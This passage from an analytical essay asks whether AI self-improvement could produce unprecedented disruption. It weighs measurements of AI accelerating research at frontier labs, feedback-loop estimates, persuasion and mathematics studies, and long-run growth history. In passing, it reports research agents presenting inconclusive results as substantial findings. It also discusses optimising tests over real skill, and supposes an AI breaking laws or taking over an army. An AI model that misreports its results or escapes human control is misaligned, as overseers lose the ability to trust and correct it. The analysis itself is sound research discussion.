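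A product above 1 today may fall below 1 later as the steps that AI can't improve come to make up most of the cost of training, as in Thorstad's example of the ten-hour job. Progress might speed up sharply for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve those steps too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of training than others. Like Narayanan, they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

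The loop can also speed up without much effect on the rest of the economy. Only the abilities that help improve algorithms have to feed back into research, and the others might improve much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which could improve its other abilities too.

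Income from better AI could pay for more chips and data, as people who expect a broad acceleration assume. That would add feedback loops beyond software research, so self-improvement might keep speeding up even if software research alone could not sustain the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues write that estimating this product, and tracking whether it is approaching 1, is arguably the most important empirical task in the debate. The hardest factor to estimate is how research effort responds to capability. The condition depends on how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly better, so it is not enough to know how much faster researchers work with AI than without it.

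## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

No AI company has published how much more research it gets done when its AI becomes slightly better. Companies have published how much of their research AI does, and others have tried to measure how much faster researchers work and how much faster the models improve. A company can score very high on one of these measures and much lower on another.

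### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says its Claude models write more than 80% of the code it merges into its own software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related figure, that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and when code is easy to produce, people ask for programs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company also found that checking the code had become the new bottleneck, because people still had to do it.

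Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents an index closer to research itself. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

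Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. The improvement behind this rise may have been more gradual than the figures suggest, because a task counts as led by Claude only once it reaches AL4, and many tasks could have been just below that level in February.

Anthropic worked out these shares from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company admits there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index measures how much work Claude leads, not how much that work improves the next model. If Claude mostly took over routine tests, researchers might make little extra progress on important ideas.

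In an early September post, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the post as an update on OpenAI's pursuit of automating research. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

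### How much faster people work

Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report published with the model). By October, some answers in informal polls on the company's Slack were as high as 12, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

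METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey on similar grounds, including its sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

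Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing work done with and without AI. In a 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive. The models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of how AI affects productivity in late 2026.

The large figures for code and the smaller ones for research can all be true. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with four for writing code and six for choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and checking results. If AI writes all the code eight times as fast, the project takes six and a half weeks, so research is only about 1.5 times as fast. A researcher asked how much AI helps may think mainly of the coding, where the change is most obvious.

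Even a large gain in productivity may speed up progress only for a while, because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at the leading companies, counting staff and computing power, has been tripling every year. At that rate, quadrupling productivity once has the same effect as about 15 months of ordinary growth in effort. Progress stays faster only if AI keeps making research more productive.

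### Whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI could also do the other six weeks of such a project. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. It could use the web but couldn't look up the answers there, because the papers hadn't been published. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

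The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. They presented inconclusive results as substantial findings.

The two agents also managed their time and money badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent even half of its budget for running the model. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so good criticism alone was evidently not enough.

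Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two research questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the co-authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that AI is a normal technology, and this result suits their view. The team published the graders' reviews, so others can check how harsh the grading was.

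Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. AI-written papers have passed it before, but when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted.

AI does much better at research tasks that a program can score. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents beat human experts at making a GPT-2-sized model train more efficiently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

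AI's research judgement also seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But choosing a good next step is easier than noticing, after three days, that the whole approach has failed. The two case studies are good evidence that AI could not take over AI research in mid-2026, but they don't rule out that AI was speeding it up, because a human researcher can still supply the judgement while an agent does all the engineering.

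### How much faster the models improve

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks of work at the company. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, including results from models Anthropic had not released. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

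The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain. If that figure is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

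Anthropic's own estimates were a little lower. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 but did not claim a doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. All these estimates are much closer to the 1.5 in the ten-week example than to the eightfold rise in lines of code.

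Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects rapid progress, says that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but that the full set, including unreleased internal models, does not. One good discovery could produce a jump, whereas a feedback loop should keep progress fast. He adds that a naive extrapolation gives full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. One year of faster progress is a weak basis for that forecast, and he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

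The result also depends on which data METR uses and how it analyzes them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report from a little-known site, other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

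Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

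METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

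### How strong the loop is

AI can double the pace of progress without the acceleration sustaining itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's strength, treating it as self-sustaining only if the product of its three factors is above 1. They put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. They used the slope of 6.5 from Epoch's index for the effect of efficiency on capability.

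With these values, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, then 0.065 points raise it by about 1%, which eventually produces another 1% gain in efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if one index point adds more than about 15% to research productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per index point by spreading the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives a compounded gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%, which is too small for the acceleration to sustain itself.

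They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a smaller gain would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% in total, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 16%, which is roughly the threshold.

The estimate of how fast efficiency grows matters just as much. The threefold figure covers better methods for the main stage of training, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all methods together. The table shows the loop's strength under both estimates, assuming research effort triples every year.

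| Productivity gain over 16 index points | Gain per point | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination is above 1. It may also be wrong to pair the tenfold estimate with a tripling of research effort, since companies have recently been using far more computing power to run AI for their own research. If effort has more than tripled, the returns are lower.

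Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The productivity figure alone could account for the gap between that and 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues' method gives 0.14 with the low end of METR's survey and efficiency tripling each year, so the loop would have to be about seven times stronger.

Naam is more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues about future acceleration, though. They expect the loop to strengthen as AI becomes more useful in research, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Naam thinks that even AI doing all the research would not be enough to produce one. His conclusion therefore can't rest only on how little AI helps researchers today. It also requires low returns from adding more AI researchers or from research itself, which is consistent with his doubts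 about large numbers of agents working in parallel.

METR's measurement of faster progress is a rough check on both estimates. As in the economic loop, a strength of 0.5 doubles the total effect of each push to progress. If AI caused all of the speedup, a lasting doubling of the pace would therefore fit a strength of about 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would fit strengths between about 0.2 and 0.7. But these figures assume that the pace has settled. With a loop stronger than 1, the pace would also double at some point and then keep rising, so the measurement can't rule out such a loop.

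### What AI researchers think

Researchers inside AI companies can see evidence that outsiders can't. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

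Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Two of the 25 dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether, but 16 gave technical reasons for doubting explosive growth. Eleven cited limits on computing power and five cited data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the main difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, and a similar problem arose in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments a year later.

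The researchers had several explanations for the divide. One who had left a leading company said that people there had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Others pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one researcher said that people who raise the subject risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

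Both sides therefore have reasons to be biased, and the interviews can't show which is right. They also can't show how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had worked on related subjects or been recommended by other participants. The interviews took place before the faster progress that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

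Eight participants said progress in programming would change their views, often meaning AI that could work alone on much longer tasks. One suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. AI has since become much better at long programming tasks. Whether it has made researchers ten times as productive is harder to judge, because their answers in a Slack poll don't measure their research output.

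### Measurements that would settle it

Companies could start by publishing how they divide their research budgets among staff, computing power for experiments, and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money well, the share that goes to running AI indicates how much AI adds to its research.

They combine this share with older estimates that imply one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. With returns to research of 1, the loop can sustain itself only if at least half of the research budget goes to running AI. At the lower estimate of 15%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, about a quarter of the budget could be enough.

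OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find AI very useful, but without the starting share, it doesn't show how strong the feedback loop between AI and AI research is. The share could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

A company could measure the missing factor more directly by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others an older one that scores five points lower, with the same computing power for experiments. With returns of 1, the teams with the newer model would have to produce about twice as much research as the others for the loop to sustain itself. An effect that large should be easier to detect than most differences between teams, provided the company judges the work by how much it improves the next model rather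 than how much code the teams write.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish figures on training compute. Without those figures, nobody can say whether efficiency is growing threefold or tenfold a year, and the same productivity gain could be above or below the threshold depending on the rate. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace of progress within weeks.

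## Whether greater intelligence gives greater power to change the world

A strong feedback loop in AI research would give companies more capable systems sooner. The disruption claim also assumes that those systems would change hospitals, factories and governments. The best-known reason for expecting this is a comparison between humans and other apes.

### Apes, brains and tools

Chimpanzees are stronger than we are and have similar bodies, but they survive in the wild only where people leave them enough forest. The argument from apes is that this is due to the difference between their minds and ours. If a fairly small difference in brains gave us control over their fate, a machine that surpasses us in intelligence as much as we surpass chimpanzees should have the same control over us.

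Humans took a long time to gain their power to change the world, which is a difficulty for the claim that greater intelligence gives greater power. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and built the first practical steam engines about 300 years ago. Somebody born 50,000 years ago had much the same brain as we have, but no more influence on the climate than a chimpanzee.

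Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, therefore distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. (Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from knowledge and tools relies on the same fact.)

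Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. An average person with a plane ticket can cross an ocean more easily than a genius with a stone axe. Jebari and Lundborg infer that machines would probably overtake human techne over a long period. A machine might outdo a person with a laptop years before it could outdo a company with factories, and human organisations could use that time to control it.

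The two arguments are compatible. Chimpanzees never accumulated much knowledge or many tools, so a difference in minds was necessary for human dominance, but it wasn't sufficient until people had spent thousands of generations accumulating both. The question for AI is how much of that delay it can skip.

A language model starts with most of what people have written down, so it doesn't have to rediscover metalworking. This weakens the case for a prolonged transition. But it also weakens the comparison with apes, because we have libraries, armies and AI systems of our own, which chimpanzees lacked when humans overtook them.

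Much practical know-how has never been written down. The economics blog Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how the company makes them so smooth, because the knowledge is spread among its employees as many small tricks. An AI that had read every book on optics would presumably still make bad mirrors at first.

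According to Noahpinion, AI could learn such tricks quickly if companies used cameras and sensors to record everything their workers did. That seems plausible, but the AI would then depend on the companies that own the factories. The argument from apes gives good reason to expect that greater intelligence will eventually bring greater power, but very little reason to expect this within months.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

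*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, suggests asking more precisely how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. Economists similarly ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. For an air force with ten planes, a fifth pilot is very useful, but an eleventh adds nothing.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that could still hold such an AI back.

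The speed of the outside world limits what greater intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and a scientist often has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next. A shortage of data is another limit. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

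Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only ten more days. Noahpinion points out, however, that some systems that people can't understand may be complicated but not chaotic. Linguists never found simple laws that explain how people communicate, yet language models can write like people. If economies or plasmas are similar, AI might learn to control them even if no human theory can describe them.

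Human institutions are Amodei's fourth limit. Laws and habits have held back nuclear power, for example, even though it works. He assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect such constraints, so this limit gives much less protection against an AI willing to break the law.

Only the fifth limit, physical law, is permanent. An intelligent system can gradually loosen the others by designing better instruments or replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells. Amodei therefore expects the early effects of intelligence to be small compared with the later ones. The framework is sensible, but applying it to any task requires working out which limit applies and how long it would take to get around it.

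### A drug trial

If a new cancer drug raises the two-year survival rate from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 3,100 patients to have a good chance of detecting such a small improvement. At 100 patients a month, recruitment takes 31 months. The researchers then have to follow the last patients for two years, so the trial takes more than four and a half years.

Now suppose an AI designs a drug that raises survival to 80%. About 80 patients are enough to detect that difference, and hospitals can recruit them within a month. The better drug cuts the length of the trial by more than half, to a little over two years, but thinking faster can't shorten the two years of waiting to see who survives.

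Amodei makes the same reply in general terms, arguing that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But those vaccines were unusually quick to test because so many people were catching the disease that researchers soon saw a difference. A drug against ageing could take decades to test.

A blood test that predicted survival could shorten drug trials, but researchers would first have to follow at least one group of patients for years to show that the test works. AI could also reduce the number of failed trials. If better predictions raised the success rate from one drug in ten to one in two, a company would need an average of two trials per success instead of ten.

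Amodei thinks most progress in biology comes from major discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that these depend more on ingenuity than on money. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

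The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. We now know that this oddity in bacteria was worth studying, but biologists in the 1980s had thousands of others to choose from, and most produced nothing important. An AI might need many experiments to find the ones worth pursuing. Even Amodei, who is very optimistic, doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year.

### Narrow and broad ability

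Amodei imagines an AI that is good at nearly everything, but a feedback loop in AI research might not produce one. The broad abilities that produce most economic output could lag under the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Suppose that each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%, so research accelerates. Suppose also that each doubling reduces by 19% how much a further 1% gain in efficiency improves broad abilities, perhaps because there is too little data about most jobs. Since 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93, broad abilities improve about 7% more slowly after each doubling. An AI company could then see an explosion in its own research while its systems' ability to run hospitals improved more and more slowly.

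Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without getting much better at the work the tests are supposed to represent. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work online, so AI can practise programming. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that more efficient learning wouldn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist.

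He also doubts that AI could simulate the missing experience. A simulated restaurant needs simulated customers, and nobody knows what real customers will want until someone offers it to them. Automatic checks can mislead even in programming. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test.

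An obvious objection is that a superintelligence wouldn't need to practise everything in advance if it could learn very quickly on the job. Reed replies that AI researchers couldn't develop such a learning method without testing it on a wide range of real problems. This is not very convincing, because humans evolved to solve problems like finding food and outwitting one another, yet we can learn calculus and contract law.

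Reed's argument also applies mainly to an AI that stays in the data centre. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and these conversations give AI companies a lot of information about real problems. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and expects it to depend on this kind of deployment. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would be hard to hide, because the AI would have to practise where other people could see it.

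There is limited evidence on how far skills carry over from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering but wrote papers that experts rejected. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that skills do carry over, since its newer models made better decisions as they improved at programming. But those models may also have had more training in making such decisions, so we can't tell whether the skill carried over from programming.

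Reed thinks AI companies would have published better evidence by now if practice on checkable tasks also helped with other tasks. This argument is weak because companies keep much of what they know about training secret. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that one gets extra practice in mathematics and programming. Experts could then compare the two copies' advice on a problem such as how to rescue a failing school, without knowing which copy gave which advice.

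### Persuasion

Persuasion could be a direct way for an intelligent AI to gain power, because an AI that can persuade people can get them to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

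The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a conversation unrelated to politics, the debaters moved opinion by about 8 points and the AI by about 13.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
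| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI won by giving people more information rather than by finding cleverer arguments. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Across all conditions, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true.

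In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Donating is a real action, but this experiment, like the earlier charity experiment, doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion.

The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An AI that spoke to voters every week might keep its effect from fading, but most voters would probably not give a campaign as much time as these participants, who had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

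### Mathematics

Mathematical research requires no laboratory or permission, so intelligence should face fewer obstacles there than almost anywhere else. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that solved or made substantial progress on long-standing problems. In October it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model.

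International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an AI model about 4,000 problems and that the resulting manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem concerning which computing tasks are inherently hard.

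As of October, independent mathematicians had not confirmed most of these results. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Seventeen faulty manuscripts out of 722 would be an excellent record, but it is far too early to treat 17 as the final count.

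For many of the results, OpenAI also released proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A complete Lean proof should rule out a wrong sign. People still have to confirm that the computer checked the statement mathematicians cared about, and then decide whether the result matters.

People also have to understand an AI's results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes how a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. This is some evidence that skill at one task does not carry over to another, because the model had apparently learned to prove theorems, which a program can check, much better than it had learned to explain them.

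OpenAI's model reportedly solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, but in October Information Age still called the result a claimed solution to one case of the problem. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the result owes more to human work than one would assume from the 88 hours.

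Even so, the progress is extraordinary, and AI has clearly changed mathematics. So far it has had much less effect outside mathematics. A theorem about fluids doesn't make an aeroplane lighter until engineers find a use for it, and many of the problems in the collection have no obvious use.

### Forecasting

An AI that could foresee wars and elections far better than anyone else would have a large advantage over its rivals. Whether this is possible depends on how much of our uncertainty about such events comes from ignorance rather than chance.

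Forecasting tournaments often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average and one who says 70% will score 0.21, which is the best average score any forecaster can expect, however intelligent.

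But the 70% may only reflect what human analysts know. If a better analysis of the same polls and speeches could correctly put the chance at 95%, the expected score would fall to about 0.05. When Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters, they are in effect predicting that such cases are rare.

Even a small advantage can be powerful if it is used often enough. A trader who wins 52% of bets at even odds makes an average of 4 pence for each pound staked. Over 10,000 independent one-pound bets, the expected profit is £400, and the trader is almost certain to be ahead. An AI could therefore become rich in financial markets without being much better than the best humans. It could not use the same method to win a war, because it would get only one attempt.

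### Software

Programming shows what happens when AI is very good at one stage of production. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

Developers who used the full range of AI tools, including agents that work on their own, recorded 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions. The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

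Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If both were initially equally important to a stage of the work, even unlimited AI output would raise production at that stage by at most 26%.

One study looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps appeared in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps. If people lack the time, writing better code wouldn't increase use much.

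The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. Developers who adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways that the comparison does not account for. Finally, the estimates cover a period when people reviewed most of the code. If AI became reliable enough to review and release code too, the figure of 0.25 would no longer apply.

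### Where ability has become power

AI has had its largest effects where the text it produces is the finished product, such as a proof or code, or where the text acts directly on a reader, as in a short conversation. The effects have been much smaller where the text is only the first step. More code has not led people to use more apps, persuasive conversations have had little effect on opinions months later, and a promising drug still has to go through trials.

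We would expect this if intelligence is one input among several. A superintelligence could still have great power, because one system might eventually handle the later steps as well. The modest effects of today's AI are also only weak evidence about a system many orders of magnitude more capable than a human at most tasks, because today's AI is far from that level.

In medicine, the most informative result would be how often AI-designed drugs succeed in large trials, compared with other drugs that entered trials in the same years. A success rate several times higher would support Amodei's reply about fewer and shorter trials. To test persuasion, a campaign could randomly choose which voters receive regular messages from an AI over several months, then compare their turnout with that of other voters. For software, a sustained rise in total use would suggest that AI had overcome the human bottlenecks.

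The most direct way to test whether greater intelligence brings greater power would be to let AI systems run real businesses. Investors could give AI managers and experienced human managers similar shops or small factories, with the same money and legal restrictions, and compare their profits after two years. If each new generation of AI out-earned the human managers by a wider margin, greater intelligence would be bringing greater power even with slow suppliers and unpredictable customers. If successive generations all earned about the same as the humans, something other than intelligence would be limiting their profits.

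## Whether the change would differ from earlier technological change

The claim of unprecedented disruption requires a break with the past, and people who make it have at least four different breaks in mind. The economy might grow faster than it ever has, people might have less time to adapt, machines might replace human labour in general instead of in some tasks, or humans might lose control over the direction of events. If AI managers out-earned human ones year after year, that would show that greater intelligence brings greater power, but not that the resulting change was unprecedented, since steam engines also made their owners rich.

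Rapid change, faster economic growth and the loss of human control could each happen without the others. Less than seven years separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the bombing of Hiroshima, which gave governments little time to adapt, but nuclear weapons hardly affected economic growth. An economy of obedient robots could grow tenfold in a decade while humans still decided what it produced. An AI that took over a country's army could end human control there without raising output.

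### The long record of growth

World output grows by roughly 3% a year, so it doubles about every 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three years. Over an 80-year life, an economy would grow about elevenfold at 3% and more than a billionfold at 30%.

A growth rate of 30% sounds absurd today, as 3% would have to a medieval farmer. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described world output over the past two million years as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. He fitted two models, one that adds the modes together and another, which he prefers, that lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

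| Growth mode | Doubling time, modes added together | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| A mode with no clear interpretation | 58 years | Not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years, once fully established |
| A next mode, if the pattern continued | About 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

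For the last row, Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he gave a doubling time of a week to a month and wrote that past transitions made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months, so his range looks too fast even on his own figures.

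Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the pattern has been a poor guide to timing. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, Hanson's preferred model would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900, the simpler one gave 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred one gave only 22-fold.

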